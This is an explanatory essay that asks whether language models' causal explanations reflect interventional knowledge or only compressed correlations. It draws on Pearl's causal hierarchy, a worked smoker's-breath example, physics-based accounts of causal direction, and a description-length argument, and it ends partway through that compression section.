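# Do language models' causal explanations track what interventions would do, or only compress correlations?

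## Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

When people ask a large language model why something happened, the reply usually contains a causal claim, a statement that one thing brought about another. A causal claim implies what would differ if the first thing changed, while a report that two things tend to occur together does not. Researchers disagree about which of these a model's explanations provide. The explanations may track interventional dependence, the relation in which setting one variable changes another or its probability. Or they may be correlational compression, a short description of which things occur together, with no guarantee about what setting one of them would do.

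In 2023, Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the modern theory of causation, gave ChatGPT a case in which a captain signals a firing squad, two soldiers shoot, and the prisoner dies. He asked what would have happened if the first soldier had held his fire. Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that the chatbot first remarked on how dangerous it is to shoot people. After some prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still have died, because the second soldier would have fired on the same signal and one shot was enough. Pearl graded this answer A+.

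To test this explanation, we have to look beyond its wording to the other answers that anyone who accepts it must also accept. If the second soldier's rifle is unloaded, the prisoner's life depends on what the first soldier does. If the signal is cancelled, the prisoner lives. Had the chatbot then said that the prisoner dies when one rifle is empty and the other soldier holds his fire, its A+ answer would look copied from a textbook. Getting every such variation right would still not be proof. "We can only falsify models but cannot prove they are correct," Pearl says in the same interview, about causal models in general.

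### Pearl's three levels

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) sorts questions by the information needed to answer them. Questions at the level of association are about how seeing one thing should change one's belief in another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. P(y | x) denotes the probability of y given that one observes x.

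The level of intervention concerns the effects of actions, such as what happens to sales if a shop doubles its price. Old sales figures aren't enough to answer this, even if they include weeks when the price was high, because whatever raised the price in those weeks may also have changed what customers wanted. Pearl writes the probability of an outcome y under an intervention as P(y | do(x)). Here do(x) is short for do(X = x), which means setting X to x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it.

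A counterfactual concerns how a particular case would have turned out if something about it had been different. For example, if Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary, a counterfactual question is what he would earn if he had finished. Someone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional ones, and someone who can answer interventional questions can also answer associational ones, but the reverse is not true. Passive observation cannot yield P(y | do(x)) without some assumption about how the data came about.

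A structural causal model is the usual way to write down such assumptions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of variables, an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and chance factors, and a probability distribution over those chance factors. The firing squad needs three equations, one for each of the two soldiers, who fire if and only if the captain signals, and one for the prisoner, who dies if either soldier fires. The signal comes from outside the model, with some probability. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a causal graph.

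Pearl's three levels are three ways of using the same equations. An observer who sees the first soldier lower his rifle can infer that no signal came, and so that the prisoner is alive. Tying the first soldier's hands is an intervention, which replaces his equation with a constant and leaves the rest alone, so the second soldier still fires on the signal. To answer the counterfactual question of what would have happened if the first soldier had not fired, one infers the signal from the known death, replaces the first soldier's equation in the same way, and runs the model forward again with the signal in place, finding that the prisoner still dies.

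The captain's signal is a confounder of the two shots, a common cause that makes them correlated though neither affects the other. Confounders are the main reason that observing a variable and intervening on it can lead to different conclusions. Another is that an arrow in a causal graph can point the wrong way, and observations may not reveal the error. The online essay *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* builds two graphs from one table of probabilities for rain, a sprinkler, a wet pavement and a slippery one. Rain wets the pavement in the first graph, while the wet pavement causes rain in the second. Both reproduce the whole table, including the 1/4 probability of rain. They differ only when someone spreads a tarpaulin to keep the pavement dry, which doesn't change the chance of rain in the first graph but sharply lowers it in the second.

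### Smoker's breath, with numbers

Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, illustrates the point with a single confounder. Smoking and smoker's breath are both correlated with cancer, but quitting smoking is a good way to reduce the risk of cancer and treating bad breath isn't. Ismael calls this the difference between information and influence.

Suppose 30% of people smoke. Of the smokers, 80% have smoker's breath and 20% get cancer. Of the nonsmokers, 10% have the same breath from some other source and 2% get cancer. Smoking is the only connection between breath and cancer, so the causal graph has an arrow from smoking to each and none between them.

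A population of 1,000 has 300 smokers, 240 of them with smoker's breath, and 700 non-smokers, 70 of them with it. Among the 310 people with smoker's breath, we expect 49.4 cancers (48 in smokers and 1.4 in non-smokers), a rate of about 0.16. Among the 690 without it, who are mostly non-smokers, we expect 24.6 cancers, a rate of about 0.036. The overall rate is 74 in 1,000, so someone who learns that a stranger has smoker's breath is right to roughly double their estimate of the stranger's cancer risk, from 0.074 to 0.16.

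Now hand all 1,000 people a mouthwash that works perfectly. There are still 300 smokers, with 60 cancers, and 700 non-smokers, with 14. The risk is 74 in 1,000, or 0.074. Give everybody a lozenge that produces smoker's breath instead, and it is again 0.074. In symbols, with S for smoking, B for breath and C for cancer:

P(C | B) = Σₛ P(C | s) P(s | B)

P(C | do(B)) = Σₛ P(C | s) P(s)

The two lines differ only in their weights, because seeing the breath changes the probability that the person smokes and setting it doesn't. The lower line is a case of Pearl's adjustment formula, which recovers the effect of an intervention from ordinary observations if we have measured the confounder and know that it is a confounder. The treatment effect of breath, which is the difference that intervening on it makes to the outcome, is zero. The treatment effect of smoking is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18.

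Ismael defines an intervention as a change that disconnects the manipulated variable from its other past causes. If people's breath improves because they quit smoking, that improvement is not an intervention on breath. Cancer rates also fall, and a careless analyst might attribute the drop to better breath. Tests of language models rely on the same distinction when they use observe/set pairs, two versions of one question in which a fact is either learned or brought about from outside.

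Confounding can make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. A model that had learned only the correlation would therefore recommend the drug. The correlation is misleading because doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug goes mainly to people who were likely to survive anyway, and it harms the others.

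*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that causal inference needs no special machinery. One can write down a second probability distribution that changes one conditional probability and keeps the others the same, then calculate as usual. This seems right as a point about notation, but the causal assumption is that the others stay the same, and observed frequencies don't contain that assumption.

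### What experiments leave open

The numbers so far don't determine whether a given one of the 60 smokers with cancer would have had it without smoking, and no experiment on the population would either. In one possible model, everyone has a fixed resistance score between 0 and 1, and non-smokers get cancer if their score is below 0.02 and smokers if theirs is below 0.2. A tenth of the smokers with cancer would then have had it anyway. In another model, the 2% who would get cancer as non-smokers are entirely different people from the 20% who would get it as smokers, so none of the smokers with cancer would have had it without smoking. The second model is biologically strange, but its equations are legitimate, and both models give the same frequencies and the same result for every intervention.

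Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, distinguish general causal relations, such as smoking raising the risk of lung cancer, from particular ones, such as whether long-term smoking caused a specific patient's cancer. A randomized trial can check a language model's claim about a general relation, but firmly establishing the right answer in a particular case generally requires knowing the structural equations, so in practice the scenario is often one that a researcher wrote.

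Removing a cause of a particular event does not always change whether the event happens. In the firing squad, each shot was enough to kill, so removing either one changes nothing, yet few people would say that neither soldier caused the death. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, discuss a related case. Event C leads to D, which leads to E, and C also blocks a second event, A, from producing E by another route. Intuitively, C is the cause of E, but without C, A would have produced E anyway. In such cases, removing the cause may change the outcome only if the backup route is kept blocked. A test that removes just the stated cause and checks whether the outcome changes will therefore wrongly fail a model that names the right cause.

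### What a training text can carry

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model processes an immense number of examples from across the internet. For text, the task is typically to predict the next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to reduce its errors. Developers then train the model further on selected examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Next-word prediction favours any regularity that helps predict the next word, whether or not that regularity is causal.

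*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) concludes that models trained on static text capture P(Y | X) but lack interventional knowledge. Pearl's 2019 article took a similar view of machine learning in general. By 2023 he had changed his mind about text. He told Mackenzie he had overlooked that the training text might itself contain causal information, and that the restrictions between levels "do not hold anymore" for this kind of data.

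Text can report the results of interventions as well as correlations. In the smoker's-breath example, medical notes that mention both bad breath and tumours carry a correlation, while a trial report stating that a randomly chosen half of the volunteers received mouthwash, and that their cancer rate didn't change, carries the result of an intervention. The model receives both as text. An appendix to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to choose experiments, argues that scientific writing contains many statements about interventions, such as a textbook remark that intervening on the middle one of three coupled oscillators decouples the two at the ends. Training on this remark makes the model more likely to produce similar statements, which tend to be true because the people who wrote such remarks understood the physics.

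A model may have both kinds of evidence and still use the wrong one. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small models from scratch on records from artificial worlds, then tested them on 50 worlds in which a hidden confounder made the correlation negative and the true effect positive. The models always had to predict what would happen under an intervention. With only observational records in the prompt, the answers gave the wrong direction for the effect in 29 worlds. A model trained and tested with records of interventions on the relevant variable got the direction right in 41. These are toy models reading numbers, far from a chatbot reading medical journals, but the results show that observational and interventional records can share a format and lead to opposite answers.

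### Claim, prediction and agreement

The question "Does the model understand causes?" combines three questions that a test can measure separately: whether the model's causal claim is correct, whether it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention, and whether the claim and the prediction agree. In the smoker's breath example, there are four possible combinations of claim and prediction.

| The model's claim | Its prediction if everyone uses the perfect mouthwash | Claim | Prediction | Do they agree? |
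|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breath does not cause cancer | Risk stays at 7.4% | right | right | yes |
| Breath does not cause cancer | Risk falls to 3.6% | right | wrong | no |
| Breath causes cancer | Risk falls to 3.6% | wrong | wrong | yes |
| Breath causes cancer | Risk stays at 7.4% | wrong | right | no |

A correct causal claim is the easiest of these to produce. In Microsoft's *The future of causal reasoning with Emre Kiciman and Amit Sharma*, one of the researchers recalls asking a GPT model whether smoking causes lung cancer and then, suspecting that this question was too common, whether lung cancer causes smoking. The model answered both correctly. But plenty of text states the answer outright, so a model could pass without being able to work out the effect of anything. Zhao and colleagues similarly object to scoring only final answers, which may come from memory or from shortcuts in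 the task. A model that had memorised the sentence about breath and otherwise learned only correlations would belong in the table's second row.

A model's agreement with itself is also a weak test, because a model can be consistently wrong. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) had models fill in the steps between a cause and an effect, then answer yes or no when asked whether each of their own steps was causal. They mostly said yes. A model in the third row would too, because it is consistent in its mistake about breath.

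A model's causal explanation can also contradict itself. In *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave six models, from a small Llama to GPT-5, descriptions of news events together with recent market prices. Each model had to draw a causal graph of how the event would spread through the market, marking every arrow as positive or negative and writing a mechanism beside it. In some of the cases the researchers examined closely, the sign on an arrow contradicted its mechanism. The graphs also didn't help much with forecasting, since adding them didn't improve both the predicted prices and the overall pattern of returns for any model. That result bears on interventions only indirectly, because nobody intervened in the market and a forecast can succeed on correlations alone.

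### The scenario and the model itself

Suppose a model estimates a patient's cancer risk at 16% and gives the patient's breath as the reason. This involves two causal claims. The medical claim is that breath affects cancer. The other is a self-explanation, a model's statement of why it gave a certain answer, and here it is that the mention of breath in the prompt raised the estimate. The self-explanation can be true while the medical claim is false. That is probably the case here, since 16% is the correct estimate for someone who only observes the breath.

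Checking the claim about the patient requires facts about patients, while checking the self-explanation requires intervening on the model, for example by deleting the breath from the prompt and seeing whether the number changes. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) reports similar experiments on open models of moderate size that wrote out an intermediate structure before answering. The answers usually fitted the structures, but when the researchers edited a structure, the answer often did not change with it, which suggests that it had not depended on the structure.

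*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses Pearl's levels to classify claims about a model's internal components. Observing that a component is active whenever the model writes about cancer establishes an association. Switching the component off and measuring the average change over a set of prompts supports a claim about an intervention. A claim about what the model would have written for a particular prompt under an edit that nobody ran is counterfactual, and the paper considers such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Researchers can at least run the same prompt again with one thing changed, whereas doctors cannot observe how a patient who smoked for thirty years would have fared without smoking.

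## The argument from physics that causation depends on a low-entropy past

Every arrow in a causal graph points one way, for example from smoking to cancer and not the reverse. The fundamental equations of physics contain no such arrows. Some physicists and philosophers infer that causation is absent at the most basic level. On this emergent-causality view, causation appears only in coarse descriptions of a world that began in a state of very low entropy, which roughly means a highly ordered one.

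In the careful form of the view, ordinary causal claims are still true, such as that smoking raises the risk of cancer and quitting lowers it. But we need to explain why such influence exists at large scales and always runs towards the future. The strong form adds that causal stories merely compress correlations. If that were right, a language model that had learned which things occur together would have nothing more to learn about causes.

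### Laws without causes

The modern debate began with a 1913 article by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. One of his examples was Newton's law of gravitation, which relates the positions of a set of bodies at some times to their positions at any other time, earlier or later. As Loewer explains in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, such laws determine the whole state of an isolated system at one time from its whole state at another. They don't pick out one part of the earlier state as the cause of some part of the later one. Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that survived, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly thought it harmless.

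The laws also work equally well in both directions of time. In *Time and Chance*, the philosopher of physics David Albert (2000) imagines a film of a baseball thrown straight up. The ball slows as it rises when the film runs forwards, and speeds up as it falls when the film runs in reverse. In both cases it accelerates towards the ground at 32 feet per second per second. Newton's law of motion relates force to acceleration, so the motion obeys it in both directions.

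Nancy Cartwright replied to Russell in 1979 that people who want to get things done need to know about causes. To prevent cancer, they need to know which of the things that go with it they can change to prevent it. Smoker's breath goes with cancer, but getting rid of it doesn't prevent the disease. Ismael, in *Causation in a Physical World*, explains why Russell's laws don't supply this knowledge. The laws determine which complete histories of the world are possible. An intervention cuts a variable off from its own causes, and no complete history that obeys the laws contains such a cut. Experimenters learn what interventions do by isolating a small part of the world and treating whatever they do to it as coming from outside.

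Some philosophers, like Hume, define the cause as the earlier of two connected events. Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, argues against this with figures for 700 patients. Of those who took a drug, 83% recovered, compared with 78% of those who didn't. But the drug-takers did worse both among patients with low blood pressure (87% against 93%) and among those with high blood pressure (69% against 73%). If blood pressure affects who takes the drug, the separate groups give the right comparison and the drug does harm. If the drug lowers blood pressure, the combined figures are the right ones and the drug helps. Comparing what happens when everyone takes the drug with what happens when nobody does would show whether it helps or harms, and this test can be described without saying whether the drug or the blood pressure came first. So it is a substantive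 fact that causes come before their effects, and it needs an explanation.

### Entropy and the Past Hypothesis

Suppose a closed box contains 100 coins. Its microstate is a complete list of which way up each coin lies, and its macrostate is the number of heads. Coarse-graining means describing the box only by its macrostate. Only one microstate has 100 heads, while about 10²⁹ have 50. The entropy of a macrostate is a constant times the logarithm of the number of microstates that fit it, so 100 heads has the lowest possible entropy and 50 has the highest. For a gas or a cup of coffee, the macrostate is described by quantities such as temperature and density, and physicists measure a volume of possible particle positions and momenta instead of counting microstates.

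A machine now picks a coin at random every second and turns it over. If the box holds 70 heads, there is a 70% chance that the next count will be 69, because 70 of the 100 coins are heads. This tendency toward an even split is a miniature version of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. But if the machine has been running for a very long time and we find 70 heads, there is also a 70% chance that the count was 69 a second *earlier*. The most likely history is that the count drifted up to 70 by chance and is about to drift back.

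Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century explanation of the second law of thermodynamics had the same problem, as Loewer (2011) recounts in *The emergence of time's arrows and special science laws from physics*. Almost all the possible arrangements of molecules in a glass of warm water with an ice cube lead to a smaller cube an hour later. But almost all of them also come from a smaller cube an hour earlier, which would mean that the ice formed by itself out of warm water. Applied to the whole universe, the reasoning implies that our books and photographs probably came together by chance, so we couldn't use them as evidence for the physics behind the reasoning.

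An assumption about the beginning removes the absurdity. If we know that the coin box held 100 heads 46 seconds ago and holds 70 now, there is about a 70% chance that it held 71 a second ago. The forecast for the next second stays the same. The Past Hypothesis is the corresponding assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Cosmology supports it. The early universe was dense and uniform, and because gravity pulls matter into clumps, an even spread of matter is the unusual, low-entropy arrangement, even though it sounds like disorder.

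Albert treats the Past Hypothesis as a law of nature. He and Loewer combine it with the laws of motion and a uniform probability distribution over the microstates in which the universe could have begun. They call this combination the Mentaculus. It yields a probability for any large-scale event given any other.

### Why influence runs towards the future

Albert and Loewer's explanation of influence starts with records. A photograph of the end of a race shows who won only if the film was blank beforehand. Snow on the ground is evidence of a snowfall last night only if the ground was bare yesterday. In both cases, we use the record and an earlier "ready" state to infer what happened in between. The low-entropy beginning serves as the ready state for the whole universe, and Loewer quotes Albert's name for it, "the mother of all ready conditions". We make no similar assumption about the universe's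 end, which is why we have records of yesterday but none of tomorrow.

*Backward Causation* (Stradis 2022) reconstructs Albert's argument from records to causes. Setting aside cases with backup causes, such as a firing squad, an event x causes an event y if both happen and y would not have happened without x. Suppose x is a woman's walk along a beach at noon. To find out whether y depended on the walk, we proceed as follows.

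1. Take the large-scale state of the world at noon and alter it just enough that she is not on the beach.
2. Spread probability evenly over all the microstates that fit the altered description.
3. Discard the microstates that could not have developed from the low-entropy beginning.
4. Run the remaining ones forwards or backwards, under the ordinary laws of motion, to the time of y.
5. Find the proportion in which y happens. If it is close to zero, y depended on x.

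Let y be a line of footprints at one o'clock. The altered noon contains no records of one o'clock, and the footprints are missing from almost all the histories that follow from it, so the walk caused them. Let y instead be the woman's breakfast at eight. The altered noon still contains the dirty plate and her memory of the meal. Given the low-entropy beginning, almost every history that leads to these traces includes the breakfast, so it would have happened without the walk. Only step 3 treats the past differently from the future.

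This rules out present actions causing past events only when those events left records. Suppose Atlantis existed and left no trace, and somebody has just kept their fingers still. In the altered present they snap their fingers instead, and there is still no trace of Atlantis, so hardly any history leading to that present contains the city. By the definition above, keeping their fingers still caused Atlantis to exist. Albert replies that nobody could ever detect such a case, because without records nobody could know that Atlantis had existed. But Stradis points out that the same reasoning applies to every forgotten splash of a carp in the Yangtze, which would make backward causation extremely common.

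Stradis's own solution is that records rarely vanish. If a carp's splash startles a dragonfly and a frog then eats the dragonfly, the traces multiply into many facts that nobody could decipher but that together still determine whether the carp splashed. This is plausible, but Stradis assumes without proof that each event leaves several traces.

The philosopher Mathias Frisch devised a case that is harder to dismiss. A melody comes twice in a piano piece, with a different ending each time. The pianist always plays the piece correctly but has lost track of how many times they have played the melody. Playing the second ending is then strong evidence that they have played the melody twice. If the ending is the only record of this, the five steps imply that the pianist's choice of ending causes something that has already happened. Ismael answers that the dependence disappears once the choice is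 an intervention. If a coin toss decides which ending the pianist plays, the ending carries no information about what came before. This answer uses the same distinction as the smoker's-breath case, between learning a fact and bringing it about, and it is better than Stradis's because it works even if no other record exists.

### The stone and the pond

In *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022), the physicist Carlo Rovelli makes a similar argument using the example of a stone falling into a calm pond. Rings of waves spread from the point of impact, and after a while the pond is calm again. We can use the laws of mechanics to work out what would have happened without the stone only if we specify the state of the pond at some time, so we have to choose what to hold fixed.

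Suppose we hold the past fixed. The pond is calm before the moment of impact, no stone arrives, and the pond stays calm.

Suppose instead that we hold the future fixed from the moment of impact, so that the rings spread across the pond exactly as they did, but nothing hit the water. The laws of mechanics allow this too. If we run them backwards from the waves, we get a past in which the water was already moving in just the way needed to produce the rings. This history looks absurd because we know that undisturbed water settles down. That tendency is thermodynamic, and it depends on a large-scale description of the pond and on the low entropy of the past. Only the history with the same past fits the world we live in, so we say that the stone caused the waves.

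In the mechanism Rovelli describes, the falling stone has far more energy than kT, the typical thermal energy of a molecule at temperature T (k is Boltzmann's constant). So the stone and the pond are out of equilibrium before they meet, and the waves are a stage in their return to equilibrium. The effect is a trace left by the intervention, much like a memory.

He then considers two situations in which entropy has no direction. In the first, everything is at or near equilibrium. The stone's energy is only about kT, so its arrival makes no detectable difference amid the random motion of the molecules, and nothing counts as its effect.

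The other is a purely mechanical collision, with no coarse description. Two stones approach with velocities v₁ and v₂ and separate with velocities w₁ and w₂. We could say that without the collision they would have kept v₁ and v₂, or equally well that they would have had w₁ and w₂ all along. Calling the later velocities the "effect" adds only that they come later. Here, Rovelli says, causation reduces to correlation. We still describe the collision in causal terms because we remember the past and plan for the future.

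He argues that this orientation of ours also comes from thermodynamics. A choice is a process in which one large-scale past can lead to several large-scale futures. The outcome is new information at the large scale, and to produce it the agent must turn some usable energy into heat, so any agent that chooses raises entropy.

### Is the direction only in the eye of the agent?

In all these arguments somebody holds the past fixed, and the direction of causation might come from this. Pearl has expressed a view close to this, that causal direction depends on how an investigator divides the world into a system and an outside that acts on it. Ismael once defended a similar position but now considers it incomplete.

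Her argument begins from the fact that nothing in the definition of an intervention requires a direction of time. We usually cut a variable off from its earlier causes and look for changes later on. We could just as well cut it off from later variables and look for changes in the past. But we would find none, Ismael argues, so long as we hold fixed the low-entropy past and the present macrostate, which includes everything that anyone could in principle read from libraries, fossils and footprints. Between them, these already settle every past event that left a large-scale record. Write M for the rest of the present macrostate, L for the low-entropy past and y for a recorded past event. Then, for an intervention on some present variable X,

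P(y | M, L, do(x)) ≈ P(y | M, L)

In statistical terms, M and L screen off y from the intervention. If we drop L, the effects of interventions on the past exactly mirror their effects on the future. So the asymmetry comes from L, a fact about the universe that no investigator chose.

Ismael's argument still relies on the macrostate, and a different choice of large-scale variables would bring out different patterns. Our senses select which patterns we see, but those patterns are real, so the causal arrow isn't merely an artefact of our senses. She compares an agent to a turbine in a hydroelectric dam, which turns with the current because people built it to exploit the current. Similarly, evolution produced creatures whose senses pick out the large-scale variables that carry usable information. A fox that knows that a hole in the ground means a rodent nearby does better than one that doesn't.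 Seeing individual molecules would hardly help the fox, because even a complete microscopic description of the hole wouldn't allow predictions without equal detail about everything that might disturb it.

Ismael acknowledges one open challenge. Rovelli has conjectured that in a world as complex as ours, some other coarse-graining would reverse the entropy gradient, and perhaps physical subsystems could interact with the world through the variables it defines. Ismael suspects that there may be physical limits on this but does not claim to have shown it.

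The philosopher Huw Price gives the agent a larger part. Following Frank Ramsey, he focuses on how we come to think in causal terms, and he thinks we do so through deliberation. People deciding what to do treat their own choice as open, so they ignore what it would otherwise reveal about its causes. Where Cartwright had added causal laws to correlations, Price says, in a passage Rovelli quotes, that we reach the distinction between causation and correlation by "taking something away" from what the correlations imply. Rovelli agrees, but he thinks deliberation is not essential. When a meteorite makes a crater on the moon, we treat its arrival as an intervention simply by ignoring where it came from.

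Price's account is not the strong form. In the smoker's-breath example, deliberation removes the evidence that breath provides about smoking, which is exactly the difference between observing the breath and setting it. Ismael says that Price and the philosopher James Woodward, who defends the objectivity of causal claims, agree on the outlines of this picture. They disagree over whether to call causation objective or perspectival.

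### Worlds in reverse

Price supports his view by imagining a region of the universe where entropy falls. Intelligent creatures there, he argues, would have a reversed sense of time, and for them causes would run in the opposite direction from ours. Williams (2022), in *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal*, disputes this. In such a world, eggs unscramble only because the particles in the egg, the pan and the air move in exact coordination.

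Williams imagines opening an office window in a time-reversed world, where entropy falls. The moving glass makes some air molecules miss collisions that would have kept entropy falling, and makes others collide when they otherwise wouldn't. Entropy begins to rise around the window, and as the disturbed molecules disturb their neighbours, it eventually rises everywhere. In our world, by contrast, almost any rearrangement of the molecules would leave entropy rising. Nobody in the reversed world could change one thing and see what difference it made without ending the fall in entropy that defines that world. Williams concludes that if causes are things that make a difference, a time-reversed world has no causes.

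Matt Farr holds that causal relations would stay the same, because the statistical patterns that reveal causal direction are the same whichever way we read the history. Williams objects that effects would then almost always come before their causes, unless we treat the two histories as descriptions of a single world, as Farr does. Treating them that way requires denying that quantities like momentum, which change sign under time reversal, are real causal properties of a state at an instant. Williams also offers a more modest conclusion, which he finds more plausible: our causal concepts developed in a world like ours, and we have no grounds for trusting them in one so different. On either of his conclusions, the entropy gradient accounts for more than the direction of causation, because without it we have no reason to think there is any causation at all.

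### Starting from the causal arrow

Most versions of this argument start from entropy and try to derive causal direction. In toy universes called causal multibaker maps, the derivation can run the other way, from causal direction to entropy. Each system in one of these universes has a visible coarse state and an endless row of hidden digits. Each time a system changes, its row shifts by one place, and a deterministic, reversible rule turns the coarse state and the digit now at the centre into a new coarse state and a new digit. The coarse states and hidden digits together therefore determine the past as well as the future. But if the hidden digits are independent and evenly distributed at the start, every step uses a fresh digit, which works like the roll of a die. The coarse states then behave exactly as a causal graph requires, with arrows pointing away from the start.

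In one such universe, a counter randomly moves up, moves down or stays put, a memory copies its value, and the counter moves again. If the sequence is played backwards, the counter has to return to exactly the value in the memory, although the two are not interacting, and then to its starting value. One can prove from the causal structure that entropy does not fall, under mild conditions, and that no memory reliably records the future. Such structure might also affect learning, since some models predict better forwards in time than backwards.

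The second law alone probably does not explain all of this causal structure. It would allow two systems that never interact to become correlated spontaneously, as long as their separate entropies rose enough to compensate, but the causal structure rules this out.

Causation in these toy universes still depends on a special beginning. Its arrows come from the independence of the hidden digits at the start, which is a kind of Past Hypothesis stated in terms of randomness. Work on the real universe has moved in a similar direction. Ismael reports that Frisch could derive the asymmetries of causal reasoning from microscopic randomness in a system's initial state, and that David Wallace thinks the randomness or uniformity of the early universe matters more than its low entropy. She regards Frisch's alternatives as different descriptions of the same asymmetry. The toy universes are highly simplified,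 with separate systems changing in discrete steps, and nobody has shown that the real universe works this way.

A more radical doubt is whether we are entitled to the Past Hypothesis. Dogramaci (2026), in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, argues that we have no principled justification for it that doesn't also lead to scepticism about the future, though laws that distinguished past from future might offer a way out. If Dogramaci is right, the problem extends well beyond causation. We know past correlations only through records, and without the Past Hypothesis those records are probably accidents. This doubt therefore gives no reason to trust correlations more than causes.

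### What the strong form still needs

Of the writers discussed here, Loewer comes closest to reducing causes to probabilities. He conjectures that every causal relation follows from the Mentaculus. He starts from the idea that a cause comes before its effect and makes it more probable, but says this needs refinement to deal with common causes, such as smoking in the smoker's-breath example.

Even if the conjecture succeeds, it won't establish the strong form, the claim that a causal story contains only a summary of which things have occurred together. The Mentaculus contains far more than such a summary. It assigns probabilities to all physically possible histories, including countless histories that never happen, so someone who had it could work out what would follow if everyone used a mouthwash that nobody has ever made.

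Rovelli states that causation "is not the same as correlation", and Ismael describes the difference between them as the reason for having causal concepts at all. Rovelli reduces causation to correlation only for the collision of two stones with no coarse description. People ask language models about patients, prices and ponds, which are large-scale things in a world of rising entropy. For such things, the physics supports a real difference between observing a variable and setting it. That physics does not imply that the causal stories people tell, or the ones a model learns from them, preserve only the correlations. Anyone who holds the strong form needs a further argument for that claim, and the main candidate concerns compression, not entropy.

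## The argument that causal structure is a form of compression

The compression argument for the strong form starts from the fact that a causal graph is a compact way to record a large table of frequencies. If that is all a causal graph is, a program could produce causal explanations by compressing data well, without learning anything about interventions. Whether this conclusion follows depends on where the data come from.

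### Description length

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a long list of data in as few bits as possible. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes a simple scheme called a two-part code. Alice first sends a model, then sends the data in a code based on that model, with short codewords for probable outcomes and long ones for improbable outcomes. The description length is the total number of bits:

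L(model) + L(data | model)

Encoding an outcome takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it, so a fifty-fifty outcome takes one bit and a one-in-a-thousand outcome takes about ten. A more detailed model can reduce the number of bits needed for the data, but the model itself then takes more bits to describe. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the lowest total. The result depends partly on the code used to describe models. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, one hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another, so a careless choice of code makes the result arbitrary.

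A causal graph lets a model use fewer numbers. A full probability table for smoking, smoker's breath and cancer has eight combinations and needs seven numbers, since the eighth follows from the rest. The graph needs only five: the share of smokers, and the probabilities of smoker's breath and of cancer for smokers and for non-smokers. If smoking had ten yes-or-no effects, the table would need 2,047 numbers and the graph 21.

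Five numbers are enough because breath and cancer are unrelated once we know whether a person smokes. A graph in which breath causes smoking and smoking causes cancer also needs five numbers for the same table, so the saving doesn't depend on which way the arrows point.

### One setting leaves the direction open

Take just smoking (X) and cancer (Y), with the earlier rates of 30% for smoking and of 20% and 2% for cancer in smokers and non-smokers. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits per person that Alice needs to report who smokes, using the best possible code. H(Y | X) is the average number she needs to report who has cancer if Bob already knows who smokes. She can also report cancer first and smoking second, and the total is the same:

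H(X) + H(Y | X) = 0.881 + 0.316 = 1.197

H(Y) + H(X | Y) = 0.381 + 0.816 = 1.197

This holds for any two variables, because both sums equal the entropy of the pair. The models are also the same size, since each order needs three numbers. More data from the same population wouldn't help distinguish the two orders, because both totals grow at the same rate. A program that compresses these data can therefore use a model in which cancer causes smoking without needing any extra bits.

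Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*, describe an exception. Suppose Y is a multiple of X plus noise that is independent of X. Unless X and the noise both follow a bell curve, X can't be written as a multiple of Y plus noise that is independent of Y. The data still take the same number of bits to encode in either order, but the two parts of the reverse model share information, so encoding them separately wastes bits. This difference doesn't appear with two yes-or-no variables.

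### Ten settings

Now suppose the data come from ten towns, with 1,000 people in each. Smoking is more common in some towns than in others, but it is equally dangerous everywhere. Here are three of the towns:

| Smokers in the town | Cancer rate among smokers | Cancer rate among non-smokers | Cancer rate in the town | Smokers among people with cancer | Smokers among people without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
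| 10% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% | 53% | 8% |
| 30% | 20% | 2% | 7.4% | 81% | 26% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 11% | 91% | 45% |

In the causal order, Alice sends 12 numbers, which are the smoking rates for the ten towns and the cancer risks for smokers and nonsmokers, which apply in every town. In the reverse order, she must send three numbers for each town, or 30 in total: the cancer rate, the share of smokers among people with cancer, and the share of smokers among people without it.

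To convert these counts into bits, we need to know how precisely to state each number. A rate estimated from n people is uncertain by roughly 1/√n, so only about √n values are worth distinguishing, and specifying one takes ½ log₂ n bits. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) gives the same leading term for a single yes-or-no probability. A rate for one town therefore takes about 4.98 bits, and a risk estimated from all 10,000 people takes about 6.64.

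Causal order: (10 × 4.98) + (2 × 6.64) ≈ 63 bits

Reverse order: 30 × 4.98 ≈ 149 bits

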